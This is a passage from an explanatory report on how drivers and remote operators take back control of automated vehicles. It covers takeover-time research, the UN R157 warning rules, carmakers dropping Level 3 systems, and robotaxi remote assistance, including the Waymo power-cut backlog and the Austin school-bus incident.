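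Simulator results are the better guide to how quickly an ordinary person reading in a Level 3 car would resume control, even if the measured times are somewhat too long. The California figures come from trained drivers who were paid to watch. Even these drivers reacted slightly more slowly as their companies' cars covered more miles, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. The correlations were very weak, at 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so accumulated mileage explains less than 3% of the variation in reaction times.

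More data of this kind is unlikely to come from California. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) notes that only the early versions of the state's annual report required companies to give takeover times.

### Why averages mislead

If a car gave drivers only the average takeover time, many would not have enough. Nobody can respond instantly, but some drivers take far longer than the rest. In the 14 studies for which Zhang and colleagues had both figures, the mean was about 12% higher than the median (the time by which half the drivers had responded), which suggests that slow responses raised the mean.

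Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, criticise designers for relying on mean and median takeover times. They asked drivers to take over at random moments in normal, non-emergency motorway driving. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the trade publication EE World. Some of the slowest could no doubt have responded sooner if necessary, but a designer can't assume that all of them could.

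Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, also describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The average still helps to predict the spread. Across Zhang and colleagues' studies, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to increase the differences between drivers.

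Körber and colleagues found that younger drivers in dense traffic took a mean of 3.52 seconds to resume control, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. These figures can illustrate how long the slowest of those drivers might take. The calculation below assumes that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve and the times have a long tail on the slow side.

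The logarithms of the times drivers take to resume control have a standard deviation σ, where σ² = ln(1 + (1.17/3.52)²), so σ ≈ 0.32. Their mean is μ = ln(3.52) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.21. One driver in a hundred therefore takes longer than e^(μ + 2.33σ), or about 7.1 seconds.

| Illustration, not measured data | Takeover time | Distance covered at a steady 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.5 s | 127 m |
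| Slowest 1 in 20 | At least 5.7 s | 205 m |
| Slowest 1 in 100 | At least 7.1 s | 256 m |
| Slowest 1 in 1,000 | At least 9.1 s | 328 m |

The slowest driver in a hundred needs twice as long as the average driver to resume control, and the car travels another 129 metres in that extra time. The drivers studied were younger and had no other task, so people who have to put something down first could take longer.

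The experiment can't confirm the figures in the bottom two rows, because its drivers had only seven seconds before reaching the obstacle. This is a general weakness of takeover experiments. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published average is too low because researchers leave out participants who never respond and so have no takeover time. The lognormal curve may also be too optimistic, because it puts the mean only 5% above the median, compared with about 12% in the studies that reported both, and doesn't allow for a driver who has fallen asleep.

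An average may not show how slow the drivers most at risk are. In dense traffic, the older drivers in the same experiment took 3.41 seconds on average, slightly less than the younger group, but their times varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.39 seconds. On the same assumption, one in a hundred of them would need about 7.9 seconds.

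## How much warning a driver needs, and how well drivers then perform

Researchers measure the quality of a takeover separately from its speed, because a driver can respond quickly but badly. A driver who acts two seconds after the takeover request may swerve into the next lane without checking it, while one who takes four seconds may look first and change lanes smoothly. Quality depends partly on the time budget, which is the time between the request and the point where the driver needs to be in control.

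### What makes a takeover good

Researchers mostly judge quality from the movements of the car.

| Measure | How researchers calculate it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest time to collision | Distance to the obstacle divided by closing speed, at its lowest point during the takeover | Drivers can improve it by braking abruptly |
| Peak braking and steering | Highest deceleration and highest sideways acceleration | A hard manoeuvre is sometimes the right one |
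| Lane keeping | Variation in the car's position across the lane, usually as a standard deviation | Hard to interpret if the driver has to change lane |
| Crashes | Share of takeovers that end in a collision | Too rare in small experiments to compare conditions |

A car closing at 20 metres a second on an obstacle 40 metres away, for example, has a time to collision of two seconds.

These measures can conflict. A 2016 study by Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover. Radlmayr and colleagues objected in 2018 that drivers often achieve it by braking suddenly, which is uncomfortable and, on a busy road, dangerous to the car behind. Liang and colleagues, who describe this dispute, found 38 indicators in the literature and no accepted standard. They warn that the choice of indicator can lead studies to opposite conclusions.

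### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known comparison of time budgets. Drivers in a simulator used a tablet computer while the car drove itself at 120 km/h, then had to avoid an obstacle in their lane. The takeover request came either 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach the obstacle. The researchers also compared both conditions with manual driving.

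Drivers took 2.10 seconds on average to respond when given 5 seconds of warning and 2.89 seconds when given 7. Gold and colleagues found that drivers with less warning decided and reacted faster but generally less well.

This is partly because the two extra seconds made drivers only 0.79 seconds slower on average, leaving them 1.21 seconds more to deal with the obstacle. At a steady 120 km/h, the average driver with the shorter budget acted 97 metres from the obstacle and would have had to brake at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. With the longer budget, the average driver acted 137 metres away and could have stopped at 4.1 m/s², firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. Drivers could also change lane, and more time makes it easier to check that the lane is free.

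Drivers given more time seem to use the extra time mainly to decide what to do. Gold and Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers with these two budgets looked at the road after 0.7 and 0.9 seconds and touched the steering wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. If these figures are comparable with the 2013 averages, more than half of the extra delay came after drivers touched the wheel.

Later experiments by Clark and Feng, Huang and Pitts, and teams led by Dogan, Shahini and Wu show a similar pattern. The table uses figures that Liang and colleagues collected. The time left is the time budget minus the average takeover time.

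| Experiment | Budgets tested (s) | Average takeover time (s) | Time left (s) | Budget recommended (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Feng, 2017 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 2.4, 5.6 | 7.5 |
| Dogan and colleagues, 2021 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 1.7, 5.2 | 8 |
| Huang and Pitts, 2022 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 2.3, 5.2 | 7 |
| Shahini and colleagues, 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 3.0, 5.6, 7.4 | At least 8 |
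| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.9, 4.0, 7.5, 11.9 | 15 |

Drivers responded more slowly when they had a longer warning, but the delay was much smaller than the extra time they gained, and in Clark and Feng's experiment there was no delay at all. Slower responses are therefore a poor argument against a longer warning.

Takeover experiments commonly give drivers 7 seconds of warning, but there is little evidence that this is a safe minimum. According to Liang and colleagues, Gold's team found that drivers still had poor situation awareness with 7 seconds. The appropriate warning time also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker concluded in 2022 that 7 seconds suited speeds of 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

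### Taking over without a deadline

Most of these experiments put drivers under pressure, but Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 study did not. Its 26 participants drove in a simulator, sometimes with something to read. Their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading.

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review in which the median delay in taking over was 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it, depending on what the driver had been doing. Many real Level 3 takeovers would be routine, such as when approaching an exit, and a short deadline would rush drivers unnecessarily.

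### How long driving stays unsteady

Drivers need time to return to normal driving after they take the wheel. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, the automation switched off at regular intervals for some drivers and when they had been looking away from the road for others. Both groups took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering and lane position. Those who could predict the switch-off were steadier and looked more consistently at the road ahead.

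At 130 km/h, a car travels more than 1.2 km in 35 seconds. Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first deliberate input, so it excludes nearly all of this period. A driver may take over quickly and still drive worse than usual for the next kilometre.

Drivers seem to perform better when they choose when to take back control. In a second 2017 paper, Eriksson and Stanton examined the first 20 seconds after drivers resumed control at their own pace. The drivers kept their position in the lane almost as well as in manual driving, though their steering varied more. This does not directly contradict Merat's result, because the studies used different measures and Eriksson and Stanton's covered only those 20 seconds. But it suggests that some of the unsteadiness comes from how the car returns control, as well as from the time spent out of the loop.

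More recent experiments have also measured drivers' physiological responses. Du and colleagues (2020) gave 102 simulator drivers either 4 or 7 seconds' warning. The shorter warning produced a stronger skin response, a sign of stress, and made drivers blink less. Heavy traffic raised heart rate more than light traffic did. Alrefaie and colleagues (2019) examined whether drivers' physiological changes were linked to the quality of the takeover, measured by how much the car's speed and heading changed.

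Liang and colleagues caution that such signals are sensitive to noise and often need sensors on the skin. A strong skin response may accompany a clumsy takeover, or a good one by a driver who was frightened. The signals are therefore useful alongside measurements of the car's movements, but a poor substitute for them.

### A budget that fits the driver

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles from 2010 to 2025 to find out how much time is enough. They conclude that outcomes improve as the time available grows beyond what the driver needs, but worsen if it is too long.

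The first half of the curve is well supported, but the decline is much less certain because it depends on which outcomes are measured. Liang and colleagues combine safety with comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to level off at long time budgets while the other two get worse. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, found little safety benefit from very long ones, and considered 10 seconds acceptable. But older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15.

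A long time budget could plausibly reduce safety. Huang and Pitts suggest that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, particularly if they can't yet see the reason for it.

Since drivers and situations differ so much, Liang and colleagues propose that the car should set the budget each time:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre. Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling in traffic at 130 km/h towards roadworks it can't handle, while the driver reads on a handheld device. The car predicts a takeover time of 3.3 seconds, as Zhang's model did for a similar case. Adding a 6-second buffer gives a time budget of 9.3 seconds, so the car must issue the request 336 metres before the roadworks. If the driver needs 7.1 seconds to take over, like the slowest in a hundred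 in the earlier illustration, only 2.2 seconds remain. Li and colleagues found in 2021 that drivers needed at least 4 seconds left when they took over to keep collisions below a preset limit, so even a 6-second buffer would be too small for that driver.

The 6 seconds in the example is the average buffer that Liang and colleagues calculated from ten experiments by subtracting takeover times from the budgets that researchers recommended. This average is a weak basis for a design because the individual buffers range from 3.9 to 11.9 seconds. It also depends heavily on which budgets researchers tested, since in eight of the ten experiments they recommended the longest budget they had tested, or the only one.

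The rule also requires the car to predict takeover time before it issues the request. Liang and colleagues rate steering and pedal sensor data as widely validated for this purpose, but attention-tracking cameras and heart-rate monitors as still emerging. Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time, so the prediction depends on the time budget it is meant to set. This effect is small enough in most of the experiments above that a designer could probably allow for it.

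Liang's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, develops the idea with simulator experiments and limits it to planned, low-urgency takeovers. These include takeovers for the end of a motorway zone, roadworks and severe weather, which the car can identify well in advance. Liang leaves obstacles that suddenly enter the lane to automated fallback. Nobody has yet fitted the upside-down U to data across the full range of budgets or shown that the rule works for ordinary owners on public roads.

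### The ten-second rule

The main international law on Level 3 cars takes a simpler approach and sets a fixed minimum warning time. *UN Regulation No 157* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2021) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for extended periods without driver input. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation. The United States and China are not parties to the underlying agreement and make their own rules.

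The first version of UN R157 limited automated lane keeping systems to 60 km/h in a single lane, which made them mainly traffic-jam assistants, as RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains in *ALKS*. An amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on lane changes and stopping safely, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car goes through these steps:

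1. It issues the request and suspends any built-in display that the driver is using for something else.
2. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning more intense and adds one that the driver can feel.
3. No sooner than 10 seconds after the request, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

The car may begin stopping sooner if the car or the system has a severe fault. The driver can override the system at any time, and the system has to keep handling traffic until the driver takes over or the car has stopped. The text reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, requires the system to handle "all situations including failures" while it is active.

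This makes the legal 10 seconds very different from the 7 seconds in Gold's experiment. Gold's drivers would hit an obstacle when the time ran out, whereas a car that follows the regulation begins to stop. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. The 10 seconds and the braking together take about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 525 metres at 130 km/h. A car can't reliably detect every obstacle half a kilometre away, so at higher speeds it must be able to handle sudden hazards by itself.

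### Sleeping and absorbed drivers

Ten seconds is probably enough for nearly everyone who is awake to take the wheel. It is longer than the 7.1 or 7.9 seconds estimated earlier for the slowest driver in a hundred, and Liang reports that Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers the same 10 seconds on the road. But some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took longer when nothing was urgent, and Merat's drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to settle down. The 10-second rule is therefore more likely to ensure that drivers take over than that they drive well.

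When a driver is absorbed in the car's display, suspending it removes the distraction and also acts as a signal. The rule covers only the car's own screens, so a paper book or a phone can still distract the driver.

People are often groggy for several minutes after waking, so a sleeping driver who wakes at the first chime may have a hand on the wheel within 10 seconds and still be unable to judge a gap in traffic. The modest delay that Zhang found for closed eyes offers little reassurance about sleeping drivers, because people with closed eyes may be awake.

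The regulation deals with this by trying to keep drivers awake. The car must check for signs that the driver is available, such as eye movements, deliberate body movements or use of the controls. If it finds too few within 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and if the driver does not respond within another 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep and stays asleep could therefore travel for about 55 seconds, or roughly 2 km at 130 km/h, before the car starts to stop.

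That is acceptable as long as the system is driving well. Stopping carries some risk, though, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is the kind of obstacle that both Ford drivers hit. It may be worse if a half-awake driver responds just in time to cancel the stop. The regulation can require proof that a driver is paying attention before it lets the system switch off, but a driver who watches the road for a moment may still be unfit to drive.

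### Why makers have pulled back from Level 3

A car that can keep driving safely for 10 seconds after something goes wrong is expensive to build. S&P Global (2026) lists lidar, radar, cameras, powerful computers and weather data among the requirements for Level 3. Customers paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a system with limited uses that regularly switched itself off. Each time it did, the driver had to take over, so buyers got less free time and more of the interruptions that people handle badly.

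In Germany, BMW introduced its system in the 7 Series in March 2024 and decided less than two years later to drop it from the revised model. The company cited limited customer benefit and weak demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The system worked only up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways. S&P Global reports that BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, did not rule out bringing it back if the business case improves. BMW had earlier postponed Level 3 in 2021 because of safety concerns, Fortune (2021) reported.

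Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot eventually reached 95 km/h on German motorways, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), but the company has now dropped it from the revised EQS as well as the S-Class. Early in 2026, the company told WardsAuto that it was developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. By November, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying that it planned to skip Level 3 and offer Level 4 in production cars after 2030, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). Burzer said that being first with a technology does not mean it meets customers' needs.

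The same decision left the United States without an eyes-off system for personal cars when Mercedes-Benz withdrew Drive Pilot, the only one available, in January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Mercedes-Benz had been the first company the California DMV (2023) allowed to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public in the state. Drive Pilot worked only in California and Nevada, at up to 40 mph, and Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that state-by-state approval was one reason for the change of plan. Its Level 2 replacement will reach selected Californian owners in December 2026 and the rest of the country in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*.

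China is still moving towards Level 3. Its recent approvals and tests show government support and engineering ambition, but they don't yet show that many private buyers will pay for the feature. Mercedes-Benz chose China as the first market for its new Level 2 system.

Level 2 has a clear commercial case. The approval for BMW's replacement lets the company offer it in 60 countries, according to electrive. Audi, which abandoned a Level 3 system it had announced in 2017, now sells hands-free Level 2 driving at up to 130 km/h in Germany, as Carscoops' *Audi Gives Its Biggest SUV Level 2 Hands-Free Driving* describes. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that upgrading its new Level 2 system to Level 3 would mainly require backup systems for steering, braking and power. Manufacturers can leave these out at Level 2 because the driver is the backup.

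## Supervising driverless vehicles from a remote centre

At Level 4, the work left to humans is mostly getting stopped or hesitant vehicles moving again, which they do from remote centres.

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how they use remote staff. According to their answers, safety is not supposed to depend on these staff. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless truck should still be safe if nobody answers its request, because it would make a manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

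Some remote staff also deal with passengers, police and tow trucks. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braking from 17 mph struck a pupil who had run out between vehicles. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi reaches a lane partly blocked by traffic cones. The companies' letters describe roughly this sequence:

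1. The software can't work out whether the lane is open. The vehicle slows or stops and sends a question to the remote centre, along with video from its cameras.
2. The request goes to a free agent. At Waymo, this has to be someone who has passed a test on that type of request.
3. The agent studies the scene. Zoox's staff can also see what the vehicle intends to do next.
4. The agent answers a factual question, approves the vehicle's plan or suggests another path.
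5. The system compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different vehicle.

Waymo says in its letter that agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that in the vast majority of cases the vehicle resolves the problem before an agent replies. As an example of the fifth step, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

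The companies' main safety argument is that the vehicle can reject bad advice. This is convincing when an agent suggests a path, because the sensors can show whether anything is in the way. It is less convincing when the agent supplies a fact the software could not establish itself, because the vehicle has little to check it against.

Shi and colleagues warn that if an agent tells the vehicle that an apparently blocked area is drivable, the vehicle may ignore an object it had detected and leave its operational design domain. The vehicle can't reliably avoid collisions outside that domain, so they argue that the agent must keep watching until the vehicle is back inside it.

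### Advice, monitoring and remote driving

Remote assistance of this kind starts with a request, whereas in continuous monitoring a person watches vehicles for trouble that the software has missed. Continuous monitoring is close to the job of a Level 2 driver, and people are likely to do it badly for the same reasons.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the company's agents do not monitor vehicles continuously. It rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight throughout. Zoox told the senator that its staff monitor the fleet but take part in a vehicle's decisions only on request. Tesla's staff watch a queue of help requests and can't connect to vehicles at will.

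A remote driver has to keep up with the traffic through a screen. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said it allows remote driving. Its operators may take control only at 2 mph or less, after other options have failed, and may then drive at up to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this because operators can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Waymo says it has never used remote drivers, but it has a tool for moving a stopped car from a traffic lane on a fast road to the shoulder. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. This would be remote driving under Shi and colleagues' distinction if the commands went straight to the car's controls.

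| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Where they work | Shifts and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | 12 hours, day or night |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | No | Nevada | Not given |
| Nuro | No | United States | Not given |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Texas, California | Typically 7½ hours of active work, with two short breaks and lunch |
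| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Typically 9 hours, some overnight; agents can log out when tired |
| Zoox | No | United States | Regular breaks; hours not given |

### Starting from nothing each time

A remote agent's work comes in short, unrelated episodes. After answering one vehicle's request, the agent moves on to another vehicle, perhaps in another city. Bainbridge's plant operators could prepare before a shift, but a remote agent may have seconds to understand a street they have never seen, without having watched what happened just before the request.

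Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FleetAgent*, use the term "context-switch cost" for the effort operators make to understand the situation again each time they switch vehicles. Research on drones suggests that this effort can be large. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many drones one person could manage. Their estimate fell by up to 67% when they included the time that drones spent waiting for the operator, mostly because the operator had lost track of the situation. Even when the drones were so automated that the operator handled only exceptions, the estimate fell by 36%.

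Those percentages probably don't apply to robotaxis, because a drone operator must keep track of a fixed set of aircraft, while a Waymo agent has no vehicle to remember between requests. Sharing requests among a pool of agents removes that burden, but it also means that no agent knows the scene beforehand.

Agents may also become tired or overloaded when they are busy, and less vigilant when they wait a long time for each request, as the people in Mackworth's experiment did. May Mobility's frequent breaks look better suited to both problems than Aurora's 12-hour shifts, although Aurora also gives breaks and trains its staff to manage fatigue. Waymo measures its agents' accuracy and speed. Quick answers keep traffic moving, but measuring speed could encourage agents to answer before they have understood the scene.

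### How many vehicles one agent can serve

The number of vehicles per agent depends on how often each vehicle needs help, how long an agent takes over each request, and how much of the agent's time the company is willing to fill:

vehicles per agent = (3,600 × share of time busy) ÷ (requests per vehicle-hour × seconds per request)

Suppose each vehicle makes one request an hour that needs an answer, and an agent takes 30 seconds to understand the scene and respond. If the company wants agents to be busy a third of the time, or 1,200 seconds an hour, one agent can serve 1,200 ÷ 30 = 40 vehicles. The request rate and handling time are invented because the companies keep the real figures secret.

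Waymo's ratio is similar. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per agent is lower, since some of the fleet is always parked or charging, but some of the 70 agents deal with collisions and other emergencies.

Waymo's figures also imply a limit on how much help its cars can be getting. With 70 people on duty at any time, staff work 11,760 hours a week, in which the cars drive about 4 million miles. That is less than 11 seconds of staff time per mile, even if nobody ever pauses. At an assumed average of 15 mph, a mile takes four minutes, so the cars could have a person's attention for at most about 4% of their driving time. If the headcount is right, Waymo can't have a hidden workforce that drives or watches every car. But staff could still intervene for 30 seconds every three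 miles, so the figures don't show that help is rare.

### When the requests come together

Sharing requests among agents works well as long as the requests arrive independently. A lone agent who is busy a third of the time will keep about one request in three waiting, but 70 agents who are each that busy will almost never all be busy at once. In a power cut, requests are no longer independent because every vehicle runs into the same problem at the same time.

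| Illustration with 40 vehicles per agent | Normal hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per vehicle for each hour of driving | 1 | 6 |
| Time per request | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Vehicles that a fully busy agent could serve | About 120 | About 20 |
| Result | Agent busy a third of the time | Vehicles stationary about half the time |

During the power cut, each vehicle drives for ten minutes before it needs an answer. The agent can handle only two vehicles a minute, so answering all 40 takes 20 minutes. Each vehicle therefore spends about ten minutes driving and ten minutes stopped, which can't be inferred from the average for the normal hour.

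On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm and that some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. It suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars it operated in the affected area. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority,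 seems to have confused stops with cars when it reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, totalling more than two and a half hours, most of it apparently on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The city acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

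Waymo told Markey that its system keeps making its own decisions while it waits for advice, but it told the Commission that cars at unlit traffic signals wait until an agent has dealt with their request. The second statement weakens the claim that driverless vehicles can manage without remote staff. A car that waits at a junction may protect its passengers but endanger someone else by blocking an ambulance.

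A network fault can be worse, because extra staff can't help vehicles they can't reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks. Companies design their vehicles to stop safely when they lose the connection, but after an earthquake hundreds might stop at once. Some robotaxis also blocked each other in December. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, says agents may need to free such vehicles in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each one as independent.

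Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests. It now gets an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This is probably more practical than keeping enough staff on duty for a rare surge, but it helps only with kinds of emergency the company has foreseen.

### Which vehicle needs attention first

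When requests outnumber agents, a person or a system has to rank the requests. Waymo told a San Francisco hearing in March 2026 that it had created a triage system for operational problems. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one waiting in a car park, but an agent can't tell which is more urgent without looking at both.

Peng and colleagues propose FleetAgent, a system that uses an AI language model to rank vehicles by urgency. Each vehicle sends a description of the lanes, the objects around it and its planned path, which takes about 40 kilobytes, compared with 25 megabytes for the raw camera images. The model writes a short explanation for the operator and scores the plan's urgency from 0 to 10, where 0 means safe and efficient, 5 means safe but inefficient, and 10 means immediate danger.

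The researchers created examples of bad plans by replacing human drivers' paths with unsuitable ones, such as one that accelerated where the driver had kept a steady speed. Another AI model drafted the explanations and scores, and people corrected them. FleetAgent's failure rate in judging when to intervene was 19.9% lower than that of a general-purpose model working from text descriptions.

The evaluation tested the software, not whether operators made better decisions with it. FleetAgent took 4.4 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 30 mph travels about 59 metres, so it is better suited to ordering a queue than to preventing a crash. A more basic problem is that the descriptions come from the vehicle's own perception. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian, the description will omit them, and the most dangerous case may get a low score.

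### A wrong answer about a school bus

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required the car to wait.

The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did, but there was no crash.

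The automation was right to stop the vehicle, but the remote agent's wrong answer set it moving again. The vehicle could in principle reject unsafe advice, but it had asked for help because it was uncertain about the fact that the agent got wrong. Its sensors could have shown that the road ahead was clear, but its uncertainty was about something else.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images, but neither problem seems likely to explain the agent's answer. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence. Several vehicles had passed the bus while it was stopped with its arms out, so a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw. The agent may have misread the video or answered too quickly, but the NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has not yet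 determined the probable cause.

Wrongly passing a bus could kill a child, whereas waiting for one unnecessarily wastes a minute or so. A designer could therefore require a second agent to agree before the vehicle moves off.

The problem in Austin also goes beyond one agent's mistake. The school district had reported several similar incidents since the start of the school year, and Waymo had already recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. The NTSB later began looking into another case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

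### The dispute over disclosure

None of the seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey how often people step in to help their driverless vehicles. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy and that the public should know how much help the vehicles need. It also criticises the lack of a common limit on transmission delay.

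Waymo replied that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its system performs, because the vehicle resolves most of them without an answer. It also regards the figures as trade secrets. May Mobility said that figures without a common standard could mislead. Motional did reveal that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but these shares don't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

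Senator Markey has the better case on disclosure, though not quite for the reason he gives. A vehicle can receive frequent help and still be at Level 4, as long as it doesn't need that help to reach safety. But every answer is another chance for a mistake like the one in Austin, and the request rate determines how badly a fleet will cope with a surge. Waymo reasonably objects to counting unanswered requests, but Markey also asked how often human input changed the vehicle's plan, and that figure would avoid the problem.

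Markey's case against overseas staff is weaker. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use them, and about half its agents work in the Philippines with Philippine driving licences. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence doesn't show that an agent knows American road rules. Waymo says it trains these agents in local rules and leaves the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. The one wrong answer that the NTSB has described came from an agent in Michigan. Local knowledge matters for things like school buses, but a test on the specific questions an agent will answer is probably a better safeguard than a general licence.

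### Rules in the United States, Germany and China

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). In March 2026, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate, and his office announced a forthcoming bill on where remote staff work, their qualifications, transmission delay and reporting. By July, federal officials were developing requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

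Some narrower rules already apply. Zoox's federal exemption for its robotaxi explicitly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting. California also has training rules for remote staff, and Nuro says the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its California-based assistants and adds them to its permits. The industry has a voluntary code from 2023, and the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against it in 2025. Missy Cummings, one of the two drone researchers and now at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed a need for regulation.

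Germany regulates the role directly in its Road Traffic Act, which requires the technical supervisor to assess manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, switch the system off when the vehicle signals the need, and contact the passengers if the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop safely by itself. Germany's detailed rules, issued in 2022, required supervisors to have an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, far more than the American companies ask for.

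In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport issued trial guidelines that allow fully automated taxis to operate with remote safety staff in designated areas if the city government agrees. The guidelines require at least one remote staff member for every three vehicles, so a fleet of 3,000 vehicles on the road would need 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as Waymo has.

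## How transmission delay adds to a remote operator's reaction

A remote operator sees the road slightly late, and the vehicle responds to the operator's commands after a further short delay. Latency is the delay between an event at one end of a link and its effect at the other. It lengthens the vehicle's stopping distance and makes the vehicle harder to steer.

### Around the loop

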